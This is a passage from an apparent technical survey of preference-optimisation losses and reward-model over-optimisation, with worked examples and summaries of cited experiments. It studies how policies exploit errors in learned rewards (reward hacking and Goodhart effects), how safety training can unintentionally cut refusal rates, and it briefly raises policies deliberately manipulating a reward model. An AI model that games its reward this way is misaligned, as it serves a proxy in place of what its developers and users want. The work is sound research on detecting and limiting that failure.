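They prove that the policy with the lowest loss is the one the two-stage procedure would produce if it found the best reward model for f and then optimised against it perfectly. The policy is therefore optimised for whatever its loss recovers from comparisons. DPO recovers Bradley–Terry scores if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and IPO recovers win rates. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, says that IPO was designed to avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption altogether.

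All six losses slope downwards at zero, so training starts by favouring the preferred answer. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a convex loss of this kind leads to the right decision between two options exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. But the guarantee is loose, because an average loss ε above its minimum only bounds the policy's error to order ε^(1/4). An excess loss of 0.0001 still allows an error of order 0.1.

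Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss among convex losses, but it isn't convex. It equals (1 − p)², where p is the logistic function of βρ, so it is squared error on a probability, the earlier example of a non-convex curve. Its second derivative is negative when βρ is below −ln 2, where p is below one third. Training starts at ρ = 0, so a pair reaches that region only if training moves it the wrong way. The gradient there is small, as it is for squared error on any confident mistake. *DPO Unchained* (2025) calls the convexity of DPO's loss "dispensable" in its subtitle.

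### What the tails do to the policy

Once the policy favours the preferred answer by a wide margin, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses still push ρ up, but more and more weakly. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop pushing once βρ reaches 1, and squared error pushes ρ back down when βρ exceeds 1.

The paper that introduced IPO illustrated the difference with three answers, an example that Tang and colleagues reuse for all six losses. Raters always prefer y₁ to the other two and y₂ to y₃, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. Widening all the gaps always lowers the logistic loss, so DPO moves towards giving y₁ a probability of 100%. This happens even with β = 1, and a larger β changes only the speed. The policy also converges to y₁ under the exponential and Savage losses. With β = 1, squared error is lowest when the answers have probabilities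 of 56%, 29% and 15%. Under the hinge loss, a policy that starts at the reference model stops at about 67%, 24% and 9%. For squared error and the hinge loss, β affects where the policy ends up. With β = 0.1, squared error gives y₁ a probability of 99.9%.

This is the same growth of scores that cross-entropy causes on separable data. The inflated gaps leave a reward model's ranking of answers unchanged, but they make a policy produce one answer almost every time, even though β was supposed to keep the policy near the reference model.

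Noise in the preferences limits how far the logistic loss pushes the margin. If raters choose y₁ over y₂ only 90% of the time, the loss for that pair is lowest at βρ = 2.2. Tang and colleagues argue that preferences are almost never deterministic in practice, so DPO behaves reasonably well. However, if each pair has only one label, disagreement between raters doesn't limit a model flexible enough to fit every label. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that DPO can keep increasing the margins when the labels are nearly separable, and that a small β keeps the updates active for longer. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 20, the policy has multiplied the odds of y₁ over y₂ by nearly 500 million, but the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to βρ is still about a quarter of its starting value.

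The fixed target of squared error has its own drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO targets the same shift from the reference model on every pair, however strongly the reference model favours either answer. Suppose the reference model gives the dispreferred answer ten times the probability of the preferred one. With β = 1, IPO's target multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e, or about 2.7, so at zero loss the policy is still about 3.7 times as likely to give the dispreferred answer.

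### How the loss ties the policy to the reference model

None of these losses explicitly penalizes moving away from the reference model, but they all limit that movement to some extent. Tang and colleagues explain this by expanding the loss around ρ = 0, where training starts.

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ²

The slope f′(0) is negative, so minimising the second term increases ρ, making the preferred answer relatively more likely. The third term grows with the square of ρ and pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Early in training, every smooth loss behaves like squared error with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This ratio is 1 for squared error and ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO should need twice the β for the same regularisation. In this approximation, the loss is lowest at ρ = 1/β for IPO and ρ = 2/β for DPO.

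The approximation soon fails for DPO. At ρ = 2/β, the expanded loss has reached its minimum, but the true logistic loss still has a gradient of magnitude 0.12 with respect to βρ. The approximation fails from the start for the hinge loss, which has no curvature at zero.

The third term also differs from the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence has the same squared form, but is averaged over answers that the policy itself generates, whereas the preference loss averages over answers in the data set. The preference loss therefore doesn't directly penalise the policy for producing answers that the data don't contain. When they trained a summarisation model, the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30 as the data-set penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3 near the reference model. Further away, the relationship became unreliable.

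A policy can minimise these losses while putting most of its probability on answers missing from the comparisons. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves this for IPO with three answers, only two of which are compared. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but doesn't limit how much probability goes to the third, so a policy can minimise it and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a similar example for DPO. If one rater prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁, the loss is lowest when the policy splits its probability equally between them, but it is just as low when the policy always produces y₃, which nobody has judged.

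### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

To test whether the shape of the loss matters in practice, Tang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on summarisation. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons and used it to relabel the data, so that its preferences defined the true objective. They then trained much smaller policies for 20,000 steps with each of the six losses, across a wide range of β, and evaluated them every 2,000 steps. They scored each policy by how often the large model preferred its summaries to those of a strong fixed policy.

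All six losses led to over-optimisation, with the win rate rising and then falling as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grew. The six curves nearly coincided, peaking at similar win rates and KL divergences. The β that reached the peak was about 1 for squared error and the truncated quadratic, and about 10 for most of the others. For the logistic loss, a β of 0.01 quickly took the policy past the peak, while a β of 100 kept it so close to the starting model that it had difficulty reaching the peak.

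The expansion around zero explains only part of this. It predicts a twofold difference in β between DPO and IPO, but the experiment found a difference closer to tenfold, although a separate breakdown of the DPO results puts DPO's best β nearer 1. The exponential loss has the same ratio as squared error, yet it regularised about as weakly as the logistic loss. By the time a policy reaches its peak, the loss's tail seems to matter more than its curvature near zero. When training used the original human labels instead and the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, all the losses did best with a β between 0.1 and 1.

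Rafailov and colleagues found larger differences between the losses. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, with seven values of β for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set.

| | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate as KL divergence grows | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls, but less often |
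| KL divergence at the same β | Higher | Higher | Generally lower |
| Largest model (6.9 billion parameters) | Over-optimises | Over-optimises | Little or no over-optimisation |

Many of the weakly regularised policies performed best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately with all three losses. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring settings could easily be noise.

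The two studies are compatible if IPO's advantage comes mainly from its stronger regularisation at a given β. In that case, IPO ends training at a lower KL divergence and fewer of its settings go past the peak, so it would still be safer for someone who picks β without much tuning. The experiments don't show that a well-tuned IPO policy is better than a well-tuned DPO policy.

A developer can't easily detect the peak from the training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues treated each policy as a reward model and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the quality of the policy's answers. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models were better at both. Training loss was no better at predicting answer quality.

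Length was again an easy feature to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues used linear regression to predict each policy's log-probability ratio from the length of the answer. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more when a policy stayed close to the reference model, at every model size. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the reference model, which resembles gradient starvation. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't remove over-optimisation, and at low KL divergence the corrected policy did worse.

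### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

All these losses depend on the two answers only through ρ, so training can lower the loss while making the preferred answer less likely. Suppose a policy starts with a probability of 20% on each answer and ends with 10% on the preferred one and 1% on the rejected one. The odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one rise from 1 to 10, and the logistic loss with β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.10. But the total probability of all other answers rises from 60% to 89%.

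Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and investigated where the probability goes. They trained a model with DPO on a single prompt asking whether it agrees with a statement, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the dispreferred answer. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

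| Model | Preferred token | Dispreferred token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

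The displacement is benign when the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers, which happened when the two tokens had similar meanings. Training with IPO gave similar results.

This happens because a language model represents the prompt and each token as vectors, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the prompt's. Training on a pair moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. As an invented example, suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, −1). Adding this to the prompt's vector changes the logit of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +2. The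 logit of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the model has also become more likely to say "Yes". If the vectors for "No" and "Never" had been less similar, the step would have raised the logit of "No".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's hidden vectors that measures how similarly the model represents the two answers. They computed it for every pair in two public data sets and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability when the score was lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure suggested in earlier work, didn't predict displacement.

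In the most serious result, DPO training meant only to make chatbots refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests and had each generate two replies to each unsafe prompt. They labelled refusals as preferred and trained the models with DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

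Adding a cross-entropy term on the preferred answer, which directly raises its probability, prevented this fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rates dropped again. The same loss therefore made a model safer or less safe depending on which pairs it was trained on.

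A fall in the preferred answer's probability isn't always a sign of trouble. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first. If it then reproduces their distribution, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over these answers is minus a KL divergence, so it becomes negative whenever the model being trained moves away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first improved as the preferred answers lost probability and declined only past a certain point. They conclude that some loss is necessary for improvement. Their argument doesn't explain all the results of Razin and colleagues, who also tested models without this first stage of training.

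Later papers propose other causes. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, so if the preferred answer has a probability of 20% and the other 1%, the slope is 20 times as steep for the dispreferred one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of DPO's gradients, which found that DPO tends to lower the dispreferred answer first and depends strongly on the starting model. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one comparison also changes the likelihood of answers with similar meanings in other comparisons, and suggests that this interference contributes to displacement. Interference can't be the whole explanation, because displacement occurs even with a single prompt. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes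 displacement to the implicit reward ignoring unseen answers, and proposes a penalty that acts mainly on low-likelihood tokens.

Papers also disagree about the remedies. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method keeps these pairs but changes how the model trains on them. On Llama-3-8B, it did better than two versions of DPO with extra loss terms against displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue. It proposes using ambiguous pairs only as comparisons, without minimising a fixed loss on them.

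### Does a different shape move the frontier?

The frontier is the best true performance that trained policies achieve at each KL divergence from the reference model. The value of β and when training stops determine a policy's operating point, meaning the divergence and performance it ends up with. Tang and colleagues' experiment suggests that changing the loss moves the operating point but barely moves the frontier.

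More recent work does report gains from changing the shape of the loss. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token. SimPO uses the logistic loss with a target margin, and RePO replaces it with a hinge that gives no gradient once a pair reaches that margin. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions.

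| Method | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.0% | 19.0% | 48.7% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| IPO | 35.9% | 22.3% | 62.6% |
| SLiC | 26.9% | 24.1% | 65.1% |
| SimPO (logistic) | 43.8% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
| RePO (hinge) | 46.7% | 30.4% | 73.6% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison of shapes, and the hinge is ahead there by 0.2 to 2.9 points. DPO and IPO also differ only in shape, and DPO does better on two of the three models. SLiC's row is weaker evidence about the hinge, because this version omits the reference model and adds a separate term for the likelihood of preferred answers. When Wu and colleagues used the hinge in DPO, the win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.3% on a second version of the Llama data and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma-2.

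They attribute the gain to pairs that stop contributing a gradient. In one run, the share of pairs without a gradient rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of 467. They also prove that the hinge is the closest convex function lying below the loss that counts misordered pairs, and argue that the two therefore have the same best solution. But the proof considers the margin of one pair at a time, and when pairs conflict, minimising the total hinge loss need not minimise the number of misordered pairs.

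RePO still over-optimises. When Wu and colleagues raised the target margin from 0 to 1, the win rate rose and then fell. Lowering the target gradually during training worked better than keeping it fixed, as one would expect if the policy needs strong updates early and overfits later. They tuned each method and reported its best result, so the gains could mean the frontier is slightly higher. But they didn't compare the methods at equal KL divergence, so we can't tell from the table whether it is.

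*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how distance from the reference model is measured and derives a new loss, SquaredPO, from the new measure. The paper proves that a divergence can resist displacement only if its defining function has its minimum where the policy gives an answer at least as much probability as the reference model does. This condition may not be sufficient. SquaredPO matched DPO on standard benchmarks, over-optimised substantially less and reduced displacement, though the main tests covered one data set and one model.

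*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that every loss in a broader family, which includes DPO, IPO and SLiC, has unavoidable limitations. The family allows any increasing function in place of the logarithm in ρ, and it allows quasi-convex losses, which never rise to a peak and then fall. Razin and colleagues' analysis of displacement also applies broadly, to any convex loss on the difference between the two log-probabilities.

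Changing the data moves the frontier more clearly. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) compares two versions of IPO that differ only in the source of the answers. The offline version trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The online version generated new answers from the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same comparisons chose between them. Both versions over-optimised on all four data sets, but the online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate. The advantage was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The researchers tuned the offline version more extensively, which if anything favoured it.

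They then tested possible explanations for the gap, which persisted with larger policies and with losses that don't compare pairs. The offline policies were better than the online ones at picking the preferred answer from a pair but worse at writing answers. Offline training improved most reliably when it used comparisons between answers close to those the starting policy would give.

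## Optimising against a learned reward

Direct preference training builds the reward model into the policy. The two-stage procedure keeps the reward model separate, so researchers can list its errors and track what optimisation does with each one.

### A rare error that wins

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and a developer measures the reward model's squared error on answers drawn from the starting policy.

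| Answer | Probability at the start | True value | Learned reward | Share of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | 82.4% |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | 15.1% |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2.5% |

The expected squared error is 0.0466, and correcting C completely would lower it only to 0.0455. When annotators compare random pairs of different answers, the reward model also ranks the better one higher 92% of the time. Yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives C, the worst of the three answers.

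The policy loses 0.5 in true value compared with always giving A, because the model underrates A by 0.28 and overrates C by 0.24. These errors add up to 0.52, which is more than the true gap of 0.5, so C scores 0.02 higher than A under the learned reward. If either score had been correct, A would have won. In general, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer can lose at most the amount by which the model underrates the best answer plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one.

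Best-of-n shows the damage building up. C has the highest learned reward, so best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the n draws.

| n | Chance of returning C | Mean learned reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.640 | 0.403 |

Up to n = 4, selection mostly replaces B with A, and the true value rises. From n = 19 onwards, the result is worse than a single random draw. Between n = 4 and n = 256, the learned reward increases by less than 0.03, while the true value falls by more than half.

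### What a small loss can guarantee

Regret is the difference in true value between the best policy and the policy that training produces. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove one reassuring and one discouraging result about regret. They measure the reward model's error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over the training distribution, divided by the true reward's range.

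When there are finitely many situations and actions and the training distribution covers all of them, a small enough error in the learned reward keeps the regret of every policy that is optimal for that reward below any chosen level. With a single prompt, this follows because if every answer has a probability of at least m and the average absolute error is ε, the error on any one answer is at most ε/m, so the regret is at most 2ε/m. For a language model, m is tiny because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely, so the guarantee requires an error far smaller than anyone can achieve.

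The discouraging result holds for a fixed training distribution and a fixed error ε. If everything a high-regret policy does makes up less than ε of the training distribution, there is a reward model with an error of at most ε for which that policy is optimal. One such model is the true reward, raised to its maximum on everything the policy does. No policy can earn more under this model, and it differs from the true reward on less than ε of the data. In the example, a reward model could score A and B exactly right and C at 0.91. Its average absolute error would be 0.01, about a twentieth of the original model's, but maximising it would still give C every time.

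This theorem shows that such a reward model exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. Still, developers can't rule that out from the average error alone.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related limit for any method that works by drawing answers from a starting policy and looking up their probabilities and learned rewards. The limit depends on coverage, which measures how rarely the starting policy produces the answers one is hoping for. If the target is a single answer with probability p, the coverage coefficient C is 1/p, so a larger C means worse coverage. For any method, and any C of at least 16 that the starting policy allows, there is a case with regret of at least

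¼ √(C × mean squared error)

If the good answer has a probability of 1% and the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret is at least 0.25, however the method uses its samples. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value. They saw this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as n grew.

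*Best-of-N* selection is affected more by a reward model's worst errors than by its typical ones, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound on its regret that grows with the reward model's largest error. A developer can try to account for this when fitting the reward model by giving more weight in the loss to answers that the optimised policy will favour. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies squared error with exponential weights, because a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β).

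In the three-answer example, weighting by the learned reward raises C's share of the squared error from 2.5% to 18% at β = 0.01 and to 62% at β = 0.005. Weighting by the true value would lower C's share, because C has the lowest true value. Higuchi and colleagues analyse an idealised version that takes its weights from the observed labels and a practical one that takes them from an earlier, frozen reward model. In a simplified two-layer network, they find that errors in the frozen model add to the regret bound and narrow the range of β over which optimisation is worthwhile.

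Another approach is to refit the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights the original training answers by how much more likely the current policy is to give them than the starting policy was. Once the policy gives C half the time, C would count 25 times as much. Refitting after every few policy updates significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method needs the starting policy's probability for every training answer, and it can't supply labels for answers that nobody compared.

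### Measuring the curve

Worst-case theorems don't predict how far a real policy can be optimised before its true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this for language models in 2022. Tracing the whole curve of true reward with human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers held out 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a policy against them.

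Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward. In both, d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted coefficients.

Best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the gain wears off. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or roughly best-of-150. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small amounts of optimisation.

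The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so their gains lasted longer. For reinforcement learning, a single value of the coefficient *a* fit the results for proxies of every size.

More training data had a similar benefit, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

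Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence for their suspicion that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. Within one family of models trained on one kind of data, the average loss may therefore be a useful guide to how far a policy can safely be optimised, even though the theorem of Fluri and colleagues allows exceptions.

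Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

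The formula for reinforcement learning can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels would help. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on new answers before each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the gain increases by bd ln k, or about 1.4bd for four rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

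Gao et al. attribute most of the eventual decline in the gold model's score to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their experiment leaves out over-optimisation caused by human labellers misjudging what they want, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. They also doubt that their policies were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for policies that are.

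### How much optimisation the data support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a model in which each possible answer has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In this model, only a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt.

A data set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The data say nothing about any other answer, and choosing one of those gives an average reward. The best that a policy can do is therefore to find the best of the compared answers, and the highest of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. A limit K on the KL divergence caps the gain in a similar way, at σ√(2K). Together these give

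gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Once K passes the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further optimisation brings no more gain. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies roughly doubling n. The ceiling on the gain rises very slowly; if p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. The exact budget is less certain than its form, because the procedure Aouad and colleagues construct to approach the ceiling has the square root of M inside the logarithm instead of M, which roughly halves the useful K.

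They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. The table shows how well four formulas fitted this peak reward for the smallest proxy, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

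| Peak gain grows with | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but they don't show which of the first two formulas fits better for this proxy. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the predicted formula fitted significantly better than ln M. Adding noise that changed a third of the labels lowered the fit to between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies.

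The theory explains why gains stop growing but not why they reverse. To show that the bound is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. They prove that any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so no policy can over-optimise this proxy. An answer that never appeared in a comparison gets the overall average and is never worth seeking out. A neural network instead extrapolates from the answers it has seen, and can give an answer like C a high score without evidence.

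The fits also concern the height of the peak, so the advice on how much KL divergence to allow rests mainly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and exponential reweighting of sampled answers but didn't train a policy. They propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

### Errors that stall training and errors that help

Reinforcement learning changes the policy gradually, which makes some errors less dangerous than best-of-n would and others more so. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest case there is one prompt, and changing the probability of one answer doesn't affect the raw scores of the others. Each answer's logit then changes at a rate of

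probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

An answer gains probability quickly only if it is both common and better than average. Shang and colleagues use this formula to work out how different errors in the proxy affect the true reward.

| Error in the learned reward | Effect under policy gradient |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can end up giving the bad answer |
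| A bad answer that is more common than the best one scores between the policy's starting average and the best answer | Harmful: the policy can stall on the bad answer |
| An answer has the wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that is very rare at the start has the wrong score | Almost harmless |
| A mediocre answer that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Can be helpful |

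The last case follows from a problem that arises even when the reward has no errors. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The policy's average reward is −0.62. The mediocre answer's logit initially grows about 17 times as fast as the best answer's, so the policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, both terms in the formula are tiny, and training almost stops.

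If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The result depends on how similarly the policy represents the two answers. If they share features, raising the mediocre answer also raises the best one, and the policy needn't get stuck.

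One experiment tested the idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both rewards worked well. There were exceptions, including cases where half points taught both instructions and the stricter reward failed.

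Shang and colleagues also used the classification to improve on ranking accuracy, the usual test of reward models. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average, since policy gradient is unlikely to move towards them. They trained four language models against 13 reward models and measured how well each test predicted the improvement in true reward, again defined by a separate reward model. The new version usually predicted it better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not help consistently, although in theory errors on them are almost harmless.

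### Rarity, size and reachability

How easily optimisation exploits an error depends on how rare the overrated answer is at the start, how much the model overrates it, and whether the method can reach it. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so answer C would do the same damage with a learned reward of 64 as with 0.64. Rarity only delays the damage. With a probability of 2%, C appears in at least half of all batches once n reaches 35, and if C were a hundred times rarer, n would have to reach about 3,500.

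Optimising with a KL penalty is sensitive to the size of the error. The optimal policy gives C more often than A only if C's lead in learned reward exceeds β ln(0.49/0.02), or 3.2β. With a lead of 0.02, this happens only if β is below about 0.006. If the learned reward for C were 1.0, a β of 0.11 would be low enough. Rarity matters much less here than under best-of-n, because making C a hundred times rarer only raises the required lead from 3.2β to 7.8β.

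Policy gradient without a penalty starts by moving away from the error. Under the formula for the simplest case, the logits of A, B and C initially change at rates of 0.033, −0.035 and 0.002, so the policy mainly replaces B with A. A's probability rises above 90% while C's falls below 1%. C has the highest learned reward and eventually overtakes A, but only after more than a hundred times as much training as the policy took to settle on A. A developer who stopped training at any reasonable point would have a good policy, whereas best-of-n with the same reward model does harm from n = 19.

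This protection depends on answers not sharing features. In a real network, an answer's logit also rises when training rewards similar answers, so a rare answer can gain probability without being sampled. A reward model that favours length overrates answers across a range of lengths, and a policy can move to longer ones step by step. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal reasoning, answers grew by 87 words on average and piled up at the length limit. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

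An overrated answer can also be common from the start. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates the exact effect of best-of-n with five possible answers and two flawed proxies. One proxy overrates two poor answers with starting probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%, and the other overrates a worthless answer with a starting probability of 50%. The starting policy's true reward is 0.31. As n grows, the true reward under the first proxy rises to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, while under the second it falls from the beginning.

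With Wahi's numbers, the expected squared error is 0.016 for the proxy with the rare flaw and 0.405 for the one with the common flaw. The fitting loss therefore makes it easy to detect the flaw that does harm immediately, but barely reflects the one that a policy exploits later. A developer who selects reward models by their average loss will tend to end up with models whose errors are rare.

But not every imperfect proxy leads to harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. They calculated policies for increasing amounts of optimisation instead of using policy gradient, which can stall. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

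Their explanation is geometric. The frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state form a point in a many-sided solid, the reward is a direction, and the best policy is the corner furthest in that direction. Small errors in the reward tilt the direction without changing which corner is furthest, so optimisation still ends at the right policy. Once the tilt passes a threshold, another corner becomes the furthest, and its policy may be much worse. The 19.3% rate depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for language models, whose reward models can also mis-score a much larger number of rare answers.

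## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Much of the damage from over-optimisation comes from answers that the starting model rarely gave. To discourage such answers, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from a reference model. How they measure that distance determines which errors in the reward are still worth exploiting.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

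For a single prompt, write π(y) for the policy's probability of answer y and π_ref(y) for the reference model's. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers the policy gives. Training with a penalty of weight β therefore maximises

average over π of [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The derivation of DPO relied on the best policy being the reference model reweighted by e^(r(y)/β). If Z is the sum of the reweighted probabilities, that policy is

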